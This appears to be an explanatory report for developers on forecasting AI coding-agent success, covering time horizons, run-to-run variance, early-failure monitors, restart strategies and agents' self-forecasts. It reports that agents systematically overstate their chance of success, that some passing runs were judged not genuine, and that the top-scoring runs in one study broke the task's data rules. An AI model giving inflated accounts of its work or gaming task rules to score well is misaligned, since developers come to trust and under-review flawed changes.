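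The high figures in the last row show that a single difficulty number for each task, shared by all agents, accounts for most of the pattern of successes and failures. Agents tend to fail on the same tasks. But it is hard for a developer to estimate that number for a task that no agent has tried.

Estimates are also less accurate for tasks from benchmarks the predictor wasn't trained on. When Ge and colleagues trained the predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, the best version, which used features from the tests and the solution, reached 0.696 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, against ceilings of about 0.91. Predictions would probably be less accurate for a developer working on a company's private code, which differs from the training benchmarks at least as much as a new benchmark does and comes without the solution.

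### Task length and time horizons

Developers often judge a task by how long it would take them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the same quantity to measure agents. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a curve of the form

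log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human time and α and β are constants for each agent. The 50% and 80% horizons are the times at which the fitted curve crosses those chances of success.

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). The ranges are wide because the tests contained few tasks that such models fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She adds that the human completion times are more likely to be guesses, not measurements, for long tasks than for shorter ones. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

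These values also become outdated quickly. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, calculate that the 50% horizon of leading agents has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in mid-March 2026 would have grown to about 50 hours by early December.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests with tasks that take humans far longer and tasks with less clear-cut goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving at work that a program can check but were weaker at work requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Along with a task's length, whether a program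 can check the result is therefore a useful clue to whether an agent will succeed.

A developer comparing a task with a published horizon needs to estimate how long the task would take a skilled person new to the code, because those are the people METR timed. A job that takes an hour for someone who knows the project might take a newcomer three, so the developer should compare three hours with the horizon. METR's tasks are also self-contained and precisely specified, and its researchers found that agents do worse on messier ones. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the passing runs as not genuine successes.

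Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time hardly changed under any variation. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A stated horizon of 12 hours could then be 5 hours or 28.

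The time a task takes a human is a good predictor of whether an AI will succeed when tasks range from seconds to days, but a much weaker one when they are of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They modelled a task's difficulty for AI as a curve that depends on human time, plus a deviation for the particular task, and estimated the curve's shape from the data. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for the models than three-minute ones, whereas five-hour tasks were much harder than half-hour ones. Many everyday bug fixes may fall within the 2-to-30-minute range, where length is a poor predictor of success.

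Long tasks that take humans similar amounts of time differ greatly in how often an agent completes them. GPT-5's 50% horizon, the human completion time at which it is expected to succeed on half of tasks, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed outcomes on the rest.

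### How quickly success falls with length

The two horizons can be compared with a simple theory of why long tasks fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a web version of the paper, he gives a rationale: a task requires getting past a series of steps, and any of them can end the attempt. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance decays. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

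p = 0.5^(t/T).

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with an 80% chance on a one-hour task would have a 64% chance on a two-hour task and a 41% chance on a four-hour one. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is T × log 0.8 / log 0.5, where T is its 50% horizon. This is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

This model fits newer data poorly. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, whereas METR's estimate is 1.5 hours. According to Metavert, the 80% horizon of recent AI systems is between a tenth and a quarter of their 50% horizon, while the model predicts about a third.

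Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the failure rate fell with task length for every model. That analysis used the Weibull distribution, which adds a second constant, k:

p = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

If k is 1, this is the original model. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 1.8 hours in the example. This is much closer to METR's 1.5 hours.

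The table compares the predictions for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's type of curve, drawn through its estimates of a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks and an 80% success rate on 1.5-hour tasks.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 84% |
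| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 39% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 28% |

The choice of curve makes little difference when the break-even probability is low. For a two-hour task like the earlier example, all three curves give at least a 77% chance of success, above the break-even probability of 37%. The choice matters more when failures are expensive. A developer who needs a 90% chance of success could delegate tasks of up to 1.8 hours if the failure rate were constant, but only about half an hour under either of the other curves. Those two differ at 99%, where Ord calculates that the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the one from METR's type of curve. The data don't strongly favour either, so task length gives almost no guidance for work that demands near-certainty.

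A falling failure rate could come from a mixture of tasks within the agent's abilities and tasks far beyond them, rather than from the agent becoming steadier as it works. The hopeless tasks would account for most failures at short lengths. The curves can't distinguish between these explanations because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't show when an attempt went wrong. The split in GPT-5's results suggests a mixture. If that is the main cause, a developer would gain more from recognizing hopeless tasks than from estimating task length more precisely.

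### Type of work

A developer always knows what kind of work a task is, and acceptance rates differ considerably between kinds. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests that five agents made to public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025, and counts a pull request as successful if the project merged it. Projects merged 84.0% of routine chores, 82.1% of documentation changes and 71.2% of refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. The rates were lower for new features (66.1%), bug fixes (66.0%) and tests (61.5%), and lowest for performance improvements (55.4%).

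Pinna and colleagues conclude that the type of task matters more than the choice of agent, but this doesn't hold for bug fixes, where projects merged 83.0% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's. That 37-point gap is larger than the 29-point gap between chores and performance work. All these agents have changed greatly since July 2025, so the ranking of task types is more likely to still hold than the percentages.

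The rates are also a biased guide to whether an agent will complete the next task, because developers chose which tasks to delegate. Suppose an agent could complete 40 of a project's 100 feature requests, and developers delegate 50 requests, including 33 of those 40. The project would merge 66% of the agent's features, close to the rate in the study. But the agent would succeed on only 7 of the 50 requests the developers kept, or 14%, so the 66% rate would greatly overstate its chance of completing one of those.

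Selection can also lower the acceptance rate. The survey described earlier found that many developers do quick tasks themselves, which keeps some of the simplest jobs out of the data. Developers may also delegate harder work as an agent improves, so its acceptance rate can stay level while its ability rises. Devin's rate rose over the period even though the share of its work devoted to features grew by almost ten percentage points.

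The data also omit many failures, because developers privately discard some attempts without opening a pull request. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests that had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator, which excludes changes that projects merged without discussion and those they ignored. Reviewers may apply lower standards to documentation than to code, which would explain part of the 16-point gap between documentation and features.

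## Why attempts at the same task differ, and whether failure shows early

An agent given the same request and the same code twice can succeed once and fail once. No forecast made before the work starts can remove that uncertainty. A developer might still save money by watching an attempt and stopping it when it goes wrong, but only if signs of failure appear early enough.

### Where the variation comes from

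A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which in theory makes every attempt identical. But computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding changes with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

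Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect in 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three open-weight models from 2025. Pairs of attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random sampling, delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. For one model, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th. That model's solve rate in one harness also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so temperature 0 can make an agent worse without making it predictable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents on web development, the same model passed 113 of 980 tasks on only one of two attempts at temperature 0.

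Small differences between attempts can grow because the agent reads back everything it has written and the output of every tool it has used. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change Django's Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over it directly. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched only the file where it expected the class, and inserted the new method where it broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

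This doesn't prove that the 94th token decided the outcome. Once two attempts diverge, they keep differing at every later step, and any of those differences could have caused the misplaced method.

Luck also affects how good a successful result is. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical spread in scores between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six pairings' average scores. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program, provided the researchers first rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules. Ten of the 312 attempts broke those rules, including the seven with the highest scores.

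### How much is luck and how much is the task

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can separate differences between tasks from chance variation between attempts. In the data that Al-Haque and Johnson analysed, the agent solved 49.8% of tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none and 17.7% on some. If every task had had the same 59.3% chance of success, about 92% would have had both successes and failures after five attempts. Most of the uncertainty about whether an attempt would succeed therefore came from not knowing which kind of task it was.

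The proportions vary with the agent and the tasks. The table adds figures for two of the pairings that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, for a small model from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), and for GPT-6 Astra on the Game tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering.

| Source and agent | Tasks | Attempts per task | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
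|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Haque and Johnson, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 45,769 | 4.8 on average | 49.8% | 17.7% | 32.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 | 500 | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 5 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, small model | 128 | 8 | 7.8% | 27.3% | 64.8% |
| *CUA-SWE*, GPT-6 Astra | 29 | 3 | 34.5% | 27.6% | 37.9% |

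The "always" and "never" columns shrink as the number of attempts grows, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Repeated attempts at the same task can be much more likely to have mixed results when the task is near the limit of an agent's ability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave current models five attempts at each of its engineering tasks, which are set in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only 9 of them. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and on all five attempts for 15. A developer who can check several results would do better with Opus 5.5, and one who needs the first attempt to be right would do better with Astra. Some tasks remain out of reach even with repeated attempts. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where an agent has to keep building on its own code, nine late-2026 models made four attempts at each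 of 69 tasks, and every attempt failed on 38 of them.

The intraclass correlation measures the balance between luck and difficulty. It is the correlation between two attempts at the same task (the ρ from the sudo L7 margins of error), and it equals the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, calculated this correlation for 147,002 recorded attempts at fixing reported issues. The attempts came from four combinations of model and harness: Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, and Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent. The correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

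Values this high make a failed first attempt very bad news about the second. Let p be the average solve rate and ρ the correlation. The chance that an agent fails once and then succeeds is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). Dividing by 1 − p, the chance that it fails the first time, leaves

chance of success after one failure = p(1 − ρ).

With an average solve rate of 50%, a second attempt would succeed 9% to 15% of the time after a first failure. That is well below the 30% that a retry needed to break even in the earlier example. After a first success, the second attempt would succeed 86% to 91% of the time.

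These correlations come from collections of tasks that range from trivial to hopeless. A developer who delegates only tasks of similar difficulty would see a lower correlation, so a failure would be less useful for predicting the result of the next attempt.

Changing the harness helps only partly. Srinivasan and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-122B's solve rates on 7,102 tasks in SWE-agent and OpenHands. The rank correlation was 0.67, which means that a task that was hard in one harness was usually hard in the other. But the average solve rate was 47.3% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in OpenHands, so a developer using the weaker harness could solve considerably more tasks by switching.

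### Looking for failure in the first 20,000 tokens

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested whether an attempt's early steps predict its outcome. They cut the records off at seven points between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens and trained programs to predict success from what the agent had done up to each point. They tested the programs only on repositories not in the training data.

The simplest predictor used counts of things such as files inspected, repeated commands, errors, edits and test runs. Another used a numerical summary of the agent's first turn and the first tool output. A third learned only from differences between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The most elaborate was a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained to read the issue and the latest part of the transcript.

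None of the predictors could tell good attempts from bad ones at 20,000 tokens. The within-task AUC was about 0.50 in all four settings, which is no better than guessing. The small language model averaged 0.50 over 32,406 attempts, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.51. The result was the same for easy tasks, where an early mistake might have stood out. The agents had already done enough work to judge. In the largest setting, 88% of the attempts still running had run a test and 33% had edited code.

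A weak signal appeared later in that setting. The within-task AUC rose to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, but only 23% of the attempts were still running at 60,000 tokens. In the other three settings, the AUC was still at chance at 40,000 tokens. Even for finished attempts, counting the parts of the correct fix that the agent's edits overlapped gave an AUC of only 0.62, and a developer doesn't have the correct fix to compare with.

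### Why monitors can look accurate

Published monitors often report an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) explains these scores using two Django tasks that one agent tried ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once.

Suppose a monitor ignores the attempts and gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance. There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten successes with one of the ten failures:

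- In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the monitor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task. The scores tie, and each pair counts as half.
- In one pair, the hard task's only success meets the easy task's only failure, and the monitor ranks them wrongly.

The total is 90 out of 100, an AUC of 0.90. But the monitor uses no information about individual attempts, so its within-task AUC is exactly 0.50.

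The problem is even harder to see in a real benchmark, which has hundreds or thousands of tasks. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared attempts from different tasks or models, so a monitor's performance on attempts at the same task had almost no effect on its overall score. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same when they gave a predictor only the success rate of a task's other attempts. Its overall AUC was 0.97, but its within-task AUC was 0.50.

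Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt or ran several existing monitors. One had a published AUC of 0.799, and their version reached 0.806, but its within-task AUC after one turn was only 0.507. They also tried reading the model's internal activations, in case these contained warnings that the transcript didn't, but the average AUC was still about 0.51. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share a large dataset of attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found similarly weak early signals in other collections, including one with 17 models and some tasks outside programming.

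Across those 17 models, failures were harder to detect in stronger agents. The weakest model had a within-task AUC of 0.83, while the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. The models differed in more than ability, so this is only an association. If it holds for the agents of late 2026, which neither study tested, developers can expect even less early warning from them.

Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful before an attempt starts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated a budget of two million tokens for 500 tasks. The agent solved 53 tasks when it tried them in turn and 162 when it favoured those another model had solved. This was close to the 173 possible with full knowledge of the agent's own success rates. The simulation also used each task's average token use from past attempts, which a developer with new tasks would have to estimate.

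### Restarting from nothing

A monitor that predicts success poorly could still improve results if starting again took few enough tokens. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by replaying the recorded attempts under a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. One policy let every attempt continue. Another waited until 20,000 tokens, then stopped the half with the lowest predicted chance of success and replaced each with a different recorded attempt at the same task. A third stopped the same number at random.

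A replacement had 55,000 tokens left. If it solved the task in 50,000, it counted as a success, and total usage was 70,000 tokens. If it needed 60,000, it ran out and counted as a failure.

| Harness and model | Continue | Restart, chosen by the monitor | Restart, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-122B | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
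| OpenHands, Qwen3.5-122B | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing solved the most tasks in every setting and also used fewer tokens on average. The researchers repeated the comparison in 224 configurations, with limits from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens and with stricter and looser rules for stopping. Continuing was better in 216 and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting raised the solve rate by less than 0.01 percentage points and cost more.

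Restarting looks worse here than it might elsewhere because some replacement attempts reached the token limit before finishing. But even without a limit, a replacement would have about the same chance of solving the task as the attempt it replaced, because the monitor can't distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed. Restarting would leave the solve rate about the same and waste the first 20,000 tokens.

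The monitor nevertheless beat random stopping with Qwen3.5-122B in both harnesses. It could do this just by recognizing hard tasks. Suppose half of all attempts are at easy tasks, where continuing succeeds 80% of the time and restarting 60%, and half are at hard tasks, where continuing succeeds 10% of the time and restarting 5%. Restarting a random half of the attempts lowers the overall solve rate by 6.25 percentage points. Restarting only the attempts at hard tasks lowers it by 2.5 points, because restarting reduces success less on those tasks. The monitor would therefore beat random stopping even though letting every attempt continue would solve more tasks.

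Srinivasan and colleagues found that this effect accounted for 1.75 points of the monitor's 1.98-point advantage in SWE-agent. The rest came from better choices among attempts at the same task. In the two settings where the monitor did worse than random stopping, it had stopped more attempts at tasks where restarting was especially costly.

Even a good alarm may not make restarting worthwhile. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider an alarm that catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 10% of successes, when half of all attempts would succeed if left alone. If a replacement has a chance p of success, restarting after each alarm changes the solve rate by

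0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05.

The first term is the failures it turns into successes, and the second is the successes it loses. The result is a gain of 35 percentage points if replacement attempts succeed 80% of the time, and a loss of 5 points if they never do. An alarm that mainly detects hard tasks goes off where replacements are least likely to succeed.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how good a monitor must be for stopping attempts early to help, when the saved tokens go to other tasks. In one dataset, the monitor needed a within-task AUC of about 0.84 with a generous budget and 0.93 with a tighter one. The early monitors they evaluated had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

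Restarting on a fixed schedule needs no monitor, but the right schedule depends on the model. Jain and Vedam replayed attempts at seven issues from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, with a limit of 30 model calls per attempt. Abandoning unfinished attempts after 16 calls raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, by 2.3 percentage points. It lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42.3 points, because many of its successes came after the 16th call. Luna's gain came from a single attempt, and the schedule made almost no difference across all 19 issues they tried with Luna.

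### Restarting with the old edits

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the main evidence for stopping attempts early. The study used a small language model to monitor each attempt and raise an alarm if it seemed likely to fail. During training, the monitor also learned to estimate how many of the tests for the bug the current code would pass. Attempts could run for up to 100 steps, and the monitor couldn't raise an alarm in the first 20.

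After an alarm, a fresh attempt began with an empty conversation and the original code. The abandoned attempt's edits were available as an optional change that the agent could inspect, apply or remove. The instructions said the edits might be correct, incomplete or wrong, and told the agent to verify them.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five attempts at each. With Qwen3.6-27B, it raised the share of successful attempts from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms gave a success rate of 66.8%.

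The monitor stopped 194 of the 500 attempts, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. When the assistant started again from nothing, it rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes, a net gain of one. When it had the old edits available, it rescued 33 failures and lost seven successes, a net gain of 26. Most of the improvement came from losing fewer of the attempts that the monitor had stopped by mistake.

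This is consistent with the other studies' results. Restarting from nothing failed here too, even though each replacement had a fresh budget. The alarms came later, when attempts at the same task are somewhat easier to tell apart. The detection rates also combine attempts at different tasks, so some of the monitor's apparent skill may come from recognizing hard tasks.

Restarting with edits used 43.8% more tokens than making one ordinary attempt per task, while restarting from nothing used 18.2% more. Restarting with edits used more partly because it waits for the abandoned attempt to finish its current edits. Two other open-weight models improved by 3 to 4 percentage points. The advantage over restarting from nothing wasn't statistically clear for either of them alone, but it was when the researchers pooled all three models.

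A developer who only wants to save money can stop attempts without replacing them. Wang and colleagues saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash, with the monitor set to stop about 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. With Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor saved 20.4%, while a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. The savings are worthwhile only if they exceed the value of the lost successes. If a success saves a developer two hours of work, losing a few can cost more than the saved tokens are worth.

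Keeping old edits doesn't always help. Jain and Vedam tested four SymPy tasks on which GPT-5.6 Luna tended to get stuck sending invalid tool requests. After three invalid requests in a row, they cleared the conversation but kept the edits. None of 20 attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without this restart, and the average cost was 57% higher. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' method, the model restarted with the old edits already in place. The tasks may also have been beyond the model, in which case no kind of restart would have worked.

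### What a developer might see that a monitor cannot

Nearly all of this evidence on early warning comes from open-weight models fixing reported bugs, mostly in Python projects with tests to check the result. The monitors had only the issue and a record of the attempt, and none used the agent's own estimate of its confidence. A developer who knows the project might notice after two minutes that the agent is editing the wrong module or has misunderstood the request, and could then correct the agent without discarding its work. None of the restart experiments allowed this kind of correction.

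The closest automatic equivalent has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues reproduced SWE-PRM, a method in which a stronger model, here Claude Sonnet 4, advises the agent during an attempt. The small Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Both changes were just short of statistical significance. Advice can disrupt an attempt that was going well, so a developer who intervenes needs to know something about the task that the agent doesn't.

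## Whether agents can forecast their own success

A developer can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, which takes one extra prompt. If the estimate were trustworthy, the developer could compare it with the break-even probability before an attempt (0.37 in the earlier two-hour example). During the attempt, a falling estimate would be a reason to step in or stop. Afterwards, the agent's estimate would help the developer decide how long to review the change.

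### Forecasts before and after an attempt

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested forecasts at all three points on 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and hidden tests determined success. A separate agent built on the same model made the forecasts. Before an attempt, it could read the issue and the repository but couldn't run code or change files. After the attempt, it could inspect the finished change in the repository but couldn't run the tests. In a variant of the post-attempt forecast, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

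| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

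Every average forecast was much too high. Using the figures from the two-hour example, a developer who trusted these averages would have delegated every task and lost 3 to 20 minutes on each, depending on the model. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%.

Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected a correct change on 30 of the 100 tasks, the three models' success rates would have been 65%, 52% and 57%, still lower than the forecasts made after the attempts.

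The forecasts also ranked the tasks poorly. Before the attempt, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5, so neither clearly beat guessing. The central estimates are close to 0.63, the value at which sorting tasks stopped changing any decision in the half-and-half example. For all three models, the AUC was slightly lower after they saw the finished change. None of those drops was statistically significant, but there is no sign that the extra information helped.

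A larger test also found that models are overconfident, and it gives firmer evidence that they can partly tell which tasks they are more likely to complete. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All of the models overestimated their success rates, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable models were no less overconfident and no better at ranking, except in the Claude family, where they improved on both. The researchers had to switch off extended reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving a forecast.

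In one task from Kaddour and colleagues' study, a plausible change raised confidence in the result. The coding agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the forecasting agent put the chance of success at 45%. It identified the biggest risk as getting the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on, right without an outside reference. The finished change added the setting, allowed for different versions of the page-rendering engine and looked coherent. The forecast rose to 82%, with the comment that the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

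A developer who believed the 82% estimate would also have reviewed the change less carefully. In the earlier model of review time, with the same example values, the best review lasts about 34 minutes at a 45% chance of success and about 20 minutes at 82%. The shorter review would catch 80% of failures, compared with 93% for the longer one.

### Confidence during an attempt

Kaddour and colleagues also had the forecasting agents read each attempt when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Average confidence fell between the first and last readings, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5.

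This loss of confidence did little to distinguish attempts that would fail from those that would succeed. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more during successful attempts (46 points) than during failed ones (38 points). A developer who stopped attempts once the forecast dropped below break-even would have been about as likely to stop an attempt that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

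The AUC stayed at about 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. It rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini, but Gemini had only 22 successes, so the rise could easily be due to chance. These figures compare attempts at different tasks, yet they are little better than the outside monitors' figures for distinguishing attempts at the same task.

When Barkan and colleagues asked for a forecast after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified tasks, some models' confidence moved in the opposite direction. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The results may differ because these agents forecast their own success, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate reader, though the models and tasks differed too.

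### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Telling the forecasting agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, though the average forecasts were still 20 to 40 percentage points too high. Each of these forecasts took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review.

One failed change was a single line meant to make a missing identifier appear in search results from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct because it added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that the code that builds the response would still leave the identifier out.

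The instruction affected the models differently. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by 11 points on tasks the model completed and 12 on tasks it failed, so it became less confident overall but no better at spotting failures. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on completed tasks and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. A developer would want this larger drop on failed tasks, but with 100 tasks the difference wasn't statistically significant for either model.

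The extra $0.29 is small compared with the cost of a 20-minute review. The list of suspected bugs may be more useful than the probability, because a developer can confirm in a few minutes that a response omits a field but can't confirm that 25% was the right estimate.

Agreement among several models is a poor sign that an ordinary forecast is correct. Before the attempts, all three models agreed on whether the agent would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

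### Newer models

More recent models still overestimate their own success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open-weight models to forecast their success on two sets of terminal tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. The other two models, both small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

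The stronger model's error may be smaller because it succeeds more often, not because it is better at predicting its own success. On the easier set of tasks, the three models' average forecasts were all between about 77% and 86%, while their actual success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. A model that always forecasts about 85% will look better calibrated as its success rate approaches 85%. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Their forecasts differed on another task, where Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

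The broadest test of late-2026 models is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, made eight attempts at each task. Attempts are scored on a scale with no pass mark, where 0 means no improvement on the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. Agents could develop their solutions using the cases provided, but were scored on hidden ones.

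After each attempt, the model that made it read the log and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models' forecasts were too high on average, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon), with a mean of 21. The models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the hidden score 80% of the time. The score fell within the range in 55% of attempts and below it in 44%.

These errors may be larger than a developer would see in everyday work. The benchmark excludes any task on which a frontier agent came close to the ceiling, which favours tasks that are harder than they look. The errors are also measured in points of quality, so they don't translate directly into probabilities of success.

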